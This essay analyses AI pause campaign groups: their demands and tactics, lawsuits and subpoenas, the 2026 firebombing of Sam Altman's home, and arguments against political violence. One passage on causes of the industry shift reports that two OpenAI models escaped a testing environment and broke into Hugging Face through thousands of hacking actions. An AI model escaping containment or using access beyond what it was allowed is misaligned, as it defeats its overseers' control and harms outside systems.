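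Far more people have protested lawfully without trouble. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people rallied outside its San Francisco headquarters. Some wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Police arrested about four people, including Reichstadter, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police intended to ticket and release those arrested.

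Prosecution has not silenced Stop AI, and it may have helped the group reach a wider audience. The defendants told KQED that they were going to court to raise awareness, not to prove their innocence. About 20 members attended a press conference on the day Kaufmyn was due in court, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. She got more publicity from her jail term than from the trial. Two months after the press conference, she was speaking to a national audience by telephone from the county jail.

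Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was also turning from company executives to City Hall because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". She said the shift had started before the court ordered her to keep away from OpenAI, so the order can't be the whole explanation. Lobbying the city's supervisors is a more conventional tactic, but they have no more power than OpenAI does to impose a worldwide ban.

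### OpenAI's subpoenas

Encode's demands and tactics are not radical, but OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025, when Encode had three employees. OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his door on a Tuesday evening as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and any communications between Encode, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. Calvin said there were none. He told the full story in October, after California adopted Encode's transparency bill, SB 53. His account appears in *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by thezvi that is highly critical of OpenAI.

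Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group called The Midas Project, received a similar subpoena at his home in Oklahoma. In Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), he says he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. He says the company instead wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

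Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas, saying that Encode's choice to support Musk in the case raised questions about who was funding Encode. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also said OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, that sending a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, and that the company had not opposed SB 53 but had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards.

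This explanation is partly reasonable, because a company has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a rival that is suing it also funds outside groups that support the lawsuit. That would justify asking about Musk's money, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed to know which journalists and lawmakers Johnston had talked to. Nobody outside the company can be sure of its motive, but the burden on the recipients was the same whatever the motive. A group with three employees has to find a lawyer and take time from its campaign to reply, and people may be less willing to talk to a group if an AI company might read the messages.

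OpenAI and Stop AI have both used subpoenas, with very different results. Altman had attorneys who could get his subpoena quashed. The procedure is the same for everyone, but it takes up a much larger share of a small nonprofit's resources than of OpenAI's.

The simpler explanation for why a moderate group attracted this pressure is that Encode had joined a lawsuit against OpenAI. Another plausible explanation follows from the cost model. A company has little reason to spend money opposing a demand that no legislature will grant, and more reason to fight one that is about to become law. Encode would then have been a target because it was likely to win. This second explanation will look stronger if pause groups begin to receive subpoenas as bills for a pause gain sponsors.

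### Spending against supporters of regulation

People in the AI industry have also paid to defeat politicians who want to regulate it. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections but cannot give money to candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In August 2026 Common Dreams reported a projection that it would spend $200 million on the midterm elections.

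Its first announced target, in November 2025, was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill to make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which is roughly what Encode wanted in California. Introducing a bill is a conventional tactic, and campaigners could not have avoided this opposition by being more moderate unless they gave up on regulation.

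Campaign spending is lawful, and politicians expect opponents to pay for advertisements against them. It doesn't punish anyone for protesting. It is most likely to affect campaigners indirectly, because a legislator who has seen a colleague attacked may decline to sponsor the next bill. However, the midterms gave legislators little reason to fear the industry's spending. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well. It also found that AI did not seem to decide many races, so the industry's money may have failed mainly because voters cared more about other issues.

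Moderate groups have avoided jail but not retaliation. Their opponents have used money and lawyers against them rather than the police, who have no role in a dispute over legislation.

### What lawmakers have agreed to

ControlAI is the best example of a group that has used conventional tactics to get politicians to listen to a radical demand. By December 2025, more than 100 British MPs and peers had signed its statement, which warned that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement did not go as far as the ban that ControlAI wants.

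The difference may explain some of ControlAI's success, since a member of Parliament who thinks a ban is unrealistic can still sign a call for regulation, and signing does not commit them to vote for anything. ControlAI gained a list of sympathetic legislators to approach about a stronger measure, but it cannot count all of them as supporters of a ban.

Connor Leahy of ControlAI has testified to the US Congress. He told Democracy Now! that most people he talks to there have not heard about the risks and are often very concerned when they do. His impression is only modest evidence of their views, because politicians tend to be polite to visitors, but it suggests that a lobbyist can demand a ban and still get meetings.

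Leahy, who spoke on the same August broadcast as Kaufmyn, wanted governments to "criminalize the creation of superintelligence" just as they ban private companies from building nuclear bombs. Stop AI's demand is similar, but Kaufmyn was speaking from jail while Leahy was describing testimony to Congress. She was in jail because of her tactics. Tactics only partly explain Leahy's access to Congress, since he also had years of experience building AI systems and an organisation with paid staff.

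### The calls from inside the companies

In the summer of 2026, people who worked on AI began asking for some of what the campaigners wanted. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow development, but not for an immediate slowdown. An open letter is a conventional tactic, though it is riskier for employees of the companies concerned than for outsiders.

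Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei then proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The table compares his proposals with PauseAI's demand.

| Amodei's proposal | PauseAI's demand | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
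| Mandatory risk assessments | Guaranteed safety before paused training resumes | A company could assess a risk and carry on |
| Outside testing, and evaluators inside the labs | An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites | Both want outside scrutiny, but PauseAI wants it under a treaty |
| Government power to block risky training | Agency approval for every large training run | Training goes ahead unless officials object, or waits until they agree |
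| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | A pause until systems are safe and under democratic control | One has a fixed length, and the other could last for decades |
| No general pause | A pause on training the most powerful systems | They disagree outright |

The two come closest in the third row. Both would let a public body stop a company from training a model, which no American law did when Amodei wrote. But their defaults differ, and this matters a great deal when evidence is scarce. If nobody can tell whether a planned model is dangerous, a government that must show the model is risky will probably let the company continue, while an agency that must be satisfied the model is safe will probably refuse.

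The waiting period would slow development without stopping it. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days and can make no progress on the next one during the wait. A delay of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to between 240 and 270 days, so progress would be a quarter to a third slower. In practice, researchers could keep working with older models, so the slowdown would be smaller.

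On the scale used earlier for groups, Amodei's plan scores 2, one less than PauseAI's demand. His rejection of a general pause is hard to reconcile with the global pause that Anthropic suggested in June. He may accept a pause that every country joins but reject one that binds only American companies. Even so, campaigners would be unwise to count him as a supporter of their main demand.

Some critics doubt that the plan is a concession. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to suit themselves. A company with thousands of employees can comply more easily than a new competitor, so some of these rules could burden Anthropic less than its rivals. Sacks has his own reasons for objecting, since the administration he advises has resisted slowing AI. His criticism applies better to paperwork and testing than to a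 government veto over training, which would threaten the largest companies most.

Earlier disputes give campaigners a reason to watch what happens after a company makes promises. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the institution responsible for it. They identified six kinds of response:

- denying responsibility;
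- denying or playing down the harm;
- restricting people's ability to challenge the system;
- justifying the algorithm;
- avoiding scrutiny;
- making strategic concessions or delaying.

They found that success was often partial or reversible, and they advise campaigners to keep up the pressure while an institution carries out what it agreed to. In February, for example, Anthropic dropped an earlier voluntary commitment to pause.

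Pi and colleagues chose well-documented cases for their variety, so their study can't show how often companies concede. Many of the cases also concerned harm already done to identifiable people. British students, for instance, forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had set their exam grades. The researchers found that outcomes depended partly on how tangible the harm was and how easily people could trace it to a particular system. This puts pause groups at a disadvantage, because the catastrophe they most want to prevent has not occurred.

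### Did campaigners cause the shift?

Campaigners had been asking companies to slow down since 2023, and in 2026 several company leaders said that they should. The campaign may not have been the reason, because other things changed in the same months, and any of them could have persuaded the executives on its own.

One was the behaviour of the AI systems. In July, GeekWire reports, two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment, reportedly carried out some 17,600 hacking actions over four days, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use to share models. The employees published their letter the same month. People who work at AI companies could see why the incident was alarming without protesters explaining it. The models were also becoming more useful for building other models, the kind of automated development the letter was about.

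Resignations are another possible cause. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a public warning, and Amodei called for a slowdown that same month. Coxon did not join the protesters outside Anthropic until November, so his presence there does not show that protests influenced his decision to resign.

The same events also helped the campaigners, since sign-ups to PauseAI's campaign surged after the September warnings. If the warnings both enlarged the movement and influenced the executives, the movement's growth and the executives' response would have coincided even if neither had affected the other.

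Some of the executives had expressed concern long before there was much of a movement to respond to. In May 2023, the month Meindertsma founded PauseAI, Altman and Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They became more willing to call for slower development in 2026, possibly because each company has less to lose from slowing down if its rivals say they will do the same.

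The companies' responses also don't match the pattern of protest very well. Stop AI aimed its early blockades at OpenAI, but Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, led the September call. During his hunger strike outside Anthropic a year earlier, Reichstadter had demanded that Amodei meet him and call for an end to the technology's development. Amodei never responded, according to Gazetteer SF. The hunger strike may have moved him privately, but it is unlikely to have caused the call, which came a year later and proposed something much weaker.

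Campaigners may still have had an indirect effect. Years of campaigning may have made "pause" a familiar word before the employees used a milder version of it, and some of the 1,100 signatories may have first thought about the issue after walking past a protest. Interviews with them could test this. ControlAI has a stronger claim to credit for its signatures in Parliament, because it wrote the statement and asked members to sign it.

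## Can a group keep its demands apart from other people's tactics?

A campaign group can decide what to ask for and what its members may do. It has much less control over what other people who share its fears do, or over whom the public blames afterwards. Groups that want AI development to stop have faced this problem twice in San Francisco, in November 2025 and April 2026. The suspect in one case had co-founded Stop AI and the suspect in the other had posted in PauseAI's online forum, although both groups forbid violence.

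### The two incidents

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Sam Kirchner of Stop AI was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people", as Goldman reports. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, during their dispute over nonviolence. No attack followed, and in mid-April 2026 Kirchner was still missing. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence in statements at the time, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

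On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but nobody was injured. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. Federal prosecutors say he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) adds that the document discussed "our impending extinction".

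Moreno-Gama's known links to the campaign groups are slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years. The group said that none explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous". He had no role in PauseAI and had not attended its events, according to the group's account in The Verge. He also joined Stop AI's forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says that he got a firm "yes" several months before the attack and never posted there again.

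State prosecutors have charged Moreno-Gama with eight offences, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that Judge Kenneth Wine refused to release him before trial because he was a danger to the public. He also faces two federal charges, one over explosives, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and one over an unregistered firearm, with a maximum of 10. Maxwell's (2026) *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman who they thought might have helped him.

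On 8 July a state judge set the defendant's preliminary hearing for 19 August. That hearing decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial, so at that point no court had ruled on his guilt. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers were not seeking it then. Prosecutors say he planned the attack for weeks. Both accounts could be true, because a person with psychosis can still make plans.

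### The argument from extinction to violence

Someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone might reason as follows:

1. AI companies will probably cause human extinction within a few years unless someone stops them.
2. Lawful methods will not stop them in time.
3. Violence against the companies or their leaders would stop or delay them.
4. It is right to harm a few people in order to save everyone.

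If all four claims were true, violence would seem justified. Many campaigners for a halt believe something close to the first claim, but that claim is a forecast and is not about methods. Anyone who rejects one of the other three can accept the forecast and still oppose violence.

The argument appeals to the size of the stakes, but it depends heavily on the claim that violence would work. About 8 billion people are alive, so an act that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. By this reckoning almost any crime could look worthwhile. But an act that raised the chance by the same amount would cause 8,000 deaths on average. Higher stakes increase the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of a success, so we can't use them to predict which of the two an attack would be.

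That claim is very weak. OpenAI has other managers who could replace Altman, and if the company closed, its rivals would still have their models and researchers. The halt that PauseAI wants requires governments to sign a treaty and inspect data centres. An attack doesn't help governments do either, and it gives them a reason to protect the companies. After the firebombing, an FBI official promised that "acts of destruction aimed at the tech sector" would meet the full force of law enforcement.

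Violence could also frighten away people in the industry who partly agree with the campaigners. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July letter asking for tools to slow development. An engineer who worries about being attacked at work has less reason to take the campaigners' side in public.

Another reply is that violence discredits the demand. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, thezvi writes, "Nothing hurts your cause more". The evidence supports a weaker claim. In the experiments on protest, violence reduced support for the groups that used it, but it sometimes raised and sometimes lowered support for peaceful groups in the same movement. American polls also show no lasting fall in support for a pause, which stood at about two-thirds both in 2025 and in September 2026, five months after the attack. However, the polls' questions differed, and the warnings from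 Anthropic's researchers that September may have won back support that the attack had lost. An attack that killed someone might also reduce support far more than one that injured nobody.

These replies concern consequences, so they don't rule out violence for someone who is convinced he has found a form that would work. The moral reply covers this case too, because thezvi holds that violence would be wrong even if it were effective. Most people accept a similar rule in other cases. For example, they would not let a surgeon kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs.

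Using force to defend others is usually justified only if the threat is imminent and there is no peaceful way to stop it. These conditions weaken the argument that people may use violence against AI executives because the executives, unlike the healthy patient, are causing the danger. An executive at home is not attacking anybody, and experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. Groups are also lobbying, suing and marching against the companies without hindrance. Wynd Kaufmyn had only blocked a door, and her planned necessity defence still had to meet a similar test about lawful alternatives.

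Another reason to follow the rule without exception is that people make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 frightened people independently consider whether violence would help, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of correctly concluding that it would not. The chance that at least one of them gets it wrong is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The person who acts would be the one with the worst judgement, and the others could not stop him by reasoning well.

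Campaigners can reject violence and still believe their own warnings, though some people suspect they don't. Someone who thinks an attack would be wrong and useless has no reason to attempt one, however frightened they are. That explains the gap Pho noted between urgency and action in the case of violence, but it is harder to explain why so few of these campaigners will block a door. The moral objection to a blockade is much weaker, so most of the explanation must be strategy, temperament or the consequences of being arrested.

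### Did the beliefs cause the violence?

The two incidents are poor evidence that a radical demand leads to violence. Kirchner helped found Stop AI in 2024 and spent more than a year campaigning nonviolently for a permanent ban. His demand was the same when he allegedly made threats, so something else must have changed. He may have lost hope in peaceful methods, been unwell, or been pushed further by the quarrel inside the group.

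Moreno-Gama's posts grew more urgent over time, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. In December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." This reads like a threat after the attack, but a moderator who saw it beforehand could easily have taken it as a call to write to Congress. Most people who write such things presumably mean nothing worse.

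Newsday (2026) reports that his lawyer blamed the attack on a mental health crisis and said he had been publicly advocating "peaceful measures" on AI. He had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. A defence lawyer has a reason to stress illness, but if the account is right, the fear of extinction may have determined whom he attacked more than whether he attacked anyone. Someone in the same condition with different beliefs might have attacked someone else, or no one.

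### When large demands lead groups to avoid disruption

Beliefs may link a group's demands to its tactics, and so may strategy, which can work in the opposite direction. *The Use of Disruptive Tactics in Protest as a Trade-Off* (Dan Wang and Alessandro Piazza, 2016) relates a movement's use of disruption to the claims it makes. Whether the publicity from disruption is worth the lost supporters and the arrests depends partly on what the group demands and who already agrees with it.

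A group with a far-reaching demand has some reason to disrupt. If officials won't meet with the group and newspapers ignore it, disruption would lose it few allies. Michaël Trazzi told Transformer that before his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, he had attended a short, small PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. In his view, campaigners put pressure on a company by "coming every day, by actually being annoying".

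PauseAI US started from an equally large demand and reached the opposite conclusion. Felix de Simone, its organising director, said that a pause was already popular and that the group's task was to turn that popularity into action. He also wanted to keep AI from dividing the political parties as climate change has. On this view, a blockade puts that public support at risk. Stop AI has less support to lose because far fewer people want a permanent ban.

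The polls probably don't explain every group's choice of tactics. Stop AI grew out of a quarrel in 2024, before the poll that separated a pause from a permanent ban, and its founders already wanted to break the law. PauseAI's recruits may also have limited its choices. Its American director, Holly Elmore, once said that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". As Freeman would have expected, a group of such people would struggle to organise a blockade even if its leaders wanted one.

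A modest demand does not guarantee mild tactics either. In 2021, Insulate Britain blocked major roads to get the government to insulate homes, a demand hardly anyone considers extreme. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group said it had not achieved its goals. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the protests had greatly raised the profile of insulation, and that more moderate groups then made progress on policy. Gas prices also rose that winter, giving people another reason to talk about insulation, so it is hard to know how much credit the protesters deserve.

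### How critics assigned blame

Observers may also connect demands with tactics that a group has never used. *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence after the firebombing. A few online commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist". The headline of Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) described him as an "AI doomer", a nickname for anyone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, including people who only sign petitions.

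Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made a more careful accusation. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but is "raising the stakes about doom". She also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will cause extinction. She argues that if prominent people keep telling young, anxious followers that everyone is about to die, some will turn to extreme action without anyone suggesting it. She pointed to the November alarm as a warning the movement had ignored.

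Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, disagreed. He distinguished groups that want to destroy technology by force from those that want regulation or a pause, and thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the second kind. In his view, ignoring people's concerns about technology can cause resentment and, at the margins, violence. He gave the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence in the early nineteenth century after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery.

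Weiss-Blatt is probably right that frightening warnings can contribute to a rare act of violence, but that does not show that campaigners in general are likely to become violent. Suppose 100,000 people actively campaign for a halt and two of them attack an AI company over extinction. Even if everyone who carried out such an attack held the campaigners' beliefs, only 0.002 per cent of the campaigners would have attacked anyone. News coverage encourages people to overestimate the likelihood of violence, because reporters write about the two attackers and have no reason to mention the other campaigners.

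Her argument also does not show that groups should stop warning people. If AI could kill everyone, people need to know, just as they need to know about a dangerous virus even though some may panic. But her argument does give campaigners a reason to describe the danger carefully. They can explain what people can lawfully do about it and avoid portraying particular executives as murderers.

Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought that the attack made her group's work more important, because nonviolent organising would "give people something other than violence to do". Weiss-Blatt's theory, by contrast, treats a protest group as a step on the way to violence. Both could be true of different people. We cannot tell from two incidents which is more common, partly because nobody hears about angry young men who calm down after joining a march.

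The effects of moderation are similarly uncertain. Stop AI's answer to Moreno-Gama made its rule clear and kept talk of violence off its forum. But he then stopped posting, so the group lost its chance to persuade him or notice him getting worse. PauseAI's server was open to the public and separate from the channels where PauseAI US organises its volunteers. Elmore said Moreno-Gama never got further in the process of joining. Vetting can keep such a person out of a group's leadership but can't stop him from reading the group's website and agreeing with it.

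This problem will grow if the movement does. If one supporter in 100,000 became violent in a given year, a movement of 10,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one case that year, and a movement of a million would be almost certain to have one. A larger movement could therefore have more violent incidents even if its members were no more violent than before, and critics would probably call the increase radicalisation.

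### How officials and companies may judge a demand

Prosecutors normally charge people for what they did, but the purpose behind an act can change how they treat it. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), federal prosecutor Craig Missakian said his office would treat the April attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama was trying to change public policy or coerce the government. Throwing the same firebomb in a private feud would not have met that condition. Some news reports quoted the remark without the "if", which made the decision sound final.

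A political demand can make the official response harsher for someone accused of violence. This is consistent with the research on policing, which found that radical claims matter little when protesters are peaceful. Lawful groups face the risk that officials or companies will start to treat the demand as a sign of future violence.

*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes a system aimed at anti-AI activism, which suggests that this may be happening at a company. An AI company has good reason to look out for threats after what happened at OpenAI. Whether such a system is reasonable depends on how it selects people. Watching for someone who talks about killing staff is ordinary security. If a system followed people because they wanted a pause, it would treat an opinion that most Americans share as evidence of danger, and it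 could discourage people who hold that opinion from joining a lawful group. Such monitoring would be company pressure like OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode, though harder for its targets to notice.

### Does distancing help?

PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) all condemned the firebombing. In *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The groups had moral reasons to condemn the attack whatever the public thought. Distancing may also help a moderate group's reputation. In the Austrian experiment *They’re going too far*, a radical flank increased support for moderate climate activists only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions.

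The gain could still be small. If the researchers had divided the 1,407 participants into three equal groups, a difference as small as 0.13 standard deviations between two of them would have been statistically significant. The benefit to moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments was about that size (0.14), and few organisations would notice it in their membership figures.

The main comparison was between distancing and endorsement, so it does not show how much better distancing is than saying nothing. No established AI group was going to endorse a firebombing, so the practical choice was between a statement and silence. Silence would probably have been worse than usual in April, because reporters were already asking PauseAI about the suspect's posts and could have reported that it declined to comment.

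The Austrian moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' tactics, which a group can do without giving up a demand it shares with the radicals. PauseAI can therefore reject Stop AI's blockades and still ask for a halt. But it may gain less from doing so than the moderate group in the experiment did. Its own demand is large, and someone who finds a pause frightening may not see PauseAI as moderate just because it obeys the law.

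Distancing can work only on people who hear about it. Suppose 40 per cent of the public hears about an attack, and a quarter of those people also hear that the campaign groups condemned it. Then 30 per cent of the public knows about the attack but not the condemnation. In an experiment, by contrast, everyone reads the moderates' response minutes after learning what the radicals did. A group can reduce the number of people who hear only about the attack by publishing its rules in advance, so that reporters can find them. PauseAI had already published a ban on violence when the questions came, so Elmore could point to it.

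Pause groups also have to decide which tactics to distance themselves from. A blockade and a firebombing both break the law, but only the firebombing could have killed someone. If PauseAI condemned both in the same terms, it might look more respectable to people who dislike all disruption. But it would also encourage the public to see Kaufmyn and Moreno-Gama as the same kind of activist, and Elmore complained in April that critics were painting everyone "with one brush".

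## Should pause groups and policy-focused groups choose different tactics?

On present evidence, neither pause groups nor policy-focused groups have a good case for blockades, though for different reasons. The two should differ more in their lawful tactics, because a pause group has to show politicians that many voters care, while a policy-focused group mainly needs the trust of the few people who decide what happens to its bill.

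### Asking for a pause within the law

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks campaigners should ask openly for what they want. She likes the word "pause" because it is short and hard to misread, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost any law, including one that suits the largest companies. She also wants companies to have to prove that a new model is safe. Even if no pause follows, she expects the demand to make licensing and testing look moderate, which fits the experiments on extreme policies.

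PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that experts are already worried and the public already wants AI to slow down. It blames the lack of a pause partly on the race between companies and between countries. PauseAI therefore tries to give politicians a reason to act. Its leaders say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. PauseAI aims to build that support through lawful marches and letters from constituents. Elmore described her group's work in Congress to Goldman as "democratic change through democratic means".

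In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that a mass movement can keep up with the technology. He points out that a movement built around stopping at GPT-4's level would have an unworkable demand today, and he expects supporters to treat any change of demand as a betrayal. But PauseAI replaced its GPT-4 threshold with vaguer wording and kept growing, so a movement can evidently revise the details if it keeps the slogan.

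His warning that other causes will take over the movement is harder to dismiss. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. The group can keep its own message on extinction but can't control what those members will settle for.

In 2023, Elmore worried that a divisive politician would adopt the slogan. She imagined Donald Trump calling for a pause and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. Instead, two politicians on the left, Sanders and Casar, took it up. The bill they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. Polls from late September 2026 suggest that the issue had not yet become partisan.

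### Narrow proposals and distance from protest

Leicht would prefer a range of small organisations that each speak for a particular group. His model is Encode, which combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against sexual images of children. Artists could campaign on copyright in the same way, and unions on jobs.

Leicht's best argument is that protests can discredit policy groups by association. Most people know little about AI safety, so the protests they see on the news may define it for them, and opponents can blame policy groups for anything the protesters do. He accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart. Shared funders make that harder. The Future of Life Institute, for example, funds PauseAI and also does its own lobbying.

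The Center for AI Safety faced this problem with one of its own employees. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the center hired John Sherman, a podcast host, to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. The center could end its connection with him because he was an employee, but it would have no such power over a protester.

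*Don't associate AI safety with activism* goes further than Leicht. The post concedes that PauseAI is not dishonest, but argues that it makes the public less trusting because it resembles groups that are dishonest. Polls have not shown this so far, since support for a pause held steady while the protests grew.

Leicht also fears that legislators will dismiss real public concern as the work of paid organisers. He thinks the Senate voted to let states keep regulating AI because the opposition to stopping them looked spontaneous. But he gives much of the credit to the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. Bannon's campaign was organised, and senators listened to it because they knew he had a following.

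Staying away from popular politics has its own risks. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that organised constituencies will shape the result. Rules that experts win quietly are also easy to repeal. Transformer lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among insiders' achievements, but the Trump administration rescinded it. A law backed by many voters might have been harder to remove.

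### Civil disobedience

Stop AI's early plan was to block OpenAI's entrance repeatedly. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser explained that the group's founders would return after each arrest until a court held them in custody, then plead necessity at trial. If they won, they hoped to be free to continue. The group claimed in a press release that a few people could "very easily" stop AGI by blockading offices and data centres this way. The organiser more cautiously expected the blockade to be a nuisance to OpenAI and to encourage worried people to act. The organiser thought that stopping AI would then take many communities working to restrict its data, uses and hardware.

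Stop AI also hoped to grow. Its website, as quoted in UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), claims that nonviolent movements can succeed quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate". In a written proposal from 2025 or earlier, the group set a target of 3.5 per cent of the population, based on Erica Chenoweth's research. In the United States that is about 12 million people, some 12,000 times the size of the largest AI rally reported in the autumn of 2026. The figure comes from campaigns to overthrow governments, as the group acknowledges in the proposal. A government falls when enough of its officials and soldiers stop obeying it, but an AI ban needs legislators to pass a law and other countries to cooperate, and nobody knows how much protest that would take.

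Stop AI's more relevant precedent is Just Stop Oil, which it credits with ending new oil and gas licences in Britain with far fewer people. The Labour Party had promised to end them in its winning 2024 election manifesto. The blockades may have helped put the promise there, but the protesters were also lucky that a party about to take power agreed with them. Neither main American party has promised to ban AGI.

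Critics have attacked the group's credibility as well as its methods. The 2024 press release put the chance that AGI would cause extinction above 99 per cent. One reader replied that people would learn that few experts agreed and would dismiss the group as cranks. Another answered that Extinction Rebellion had grown despite claims that went beyond the science.

Stop AI's written proposal gives legislators a better reason for doubt. It would eventually limit the training of any neural network to 10¹² operations, ten trillion times fewer than its estimate for GPT-4. A laptop can perform that many operations in seconds, so the limit would rule out almost every useful neural network, including many that nobody thinks could threaten humanity. Stop AI would have trouble defending that limit to legislators even if it had never blocked a door.

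Some people who dislike Stop AI's methods still want a group like it to exist. They argue that authorities will compromise with peaceful campaigners if refusing would drive people to the radicals. But this depends on the radicals being a serious problem for the authorities, and a protest by three people outside an office is too small to be one.

### Lobbying for a ban

ControlAI's leaders think the main obstacle is ignorance. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report that most of the lawmakers they meet have never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction plainly. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* reports that by early 2026 the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and 112 supported its campaign, although other experts had told ControlAI that politicians would not listen to plain talk about extinction.

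A large demand can also come with smaller steps. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* includes a licensing system and limits on automated AI research, so a lawmaker who won't support a ban still has something to propose. In March 2026, for example, a group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency.

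lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI and declares the conflict of interest. By May ControlAI had 125 signatures after 16 months, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, had gained about 45 a year.

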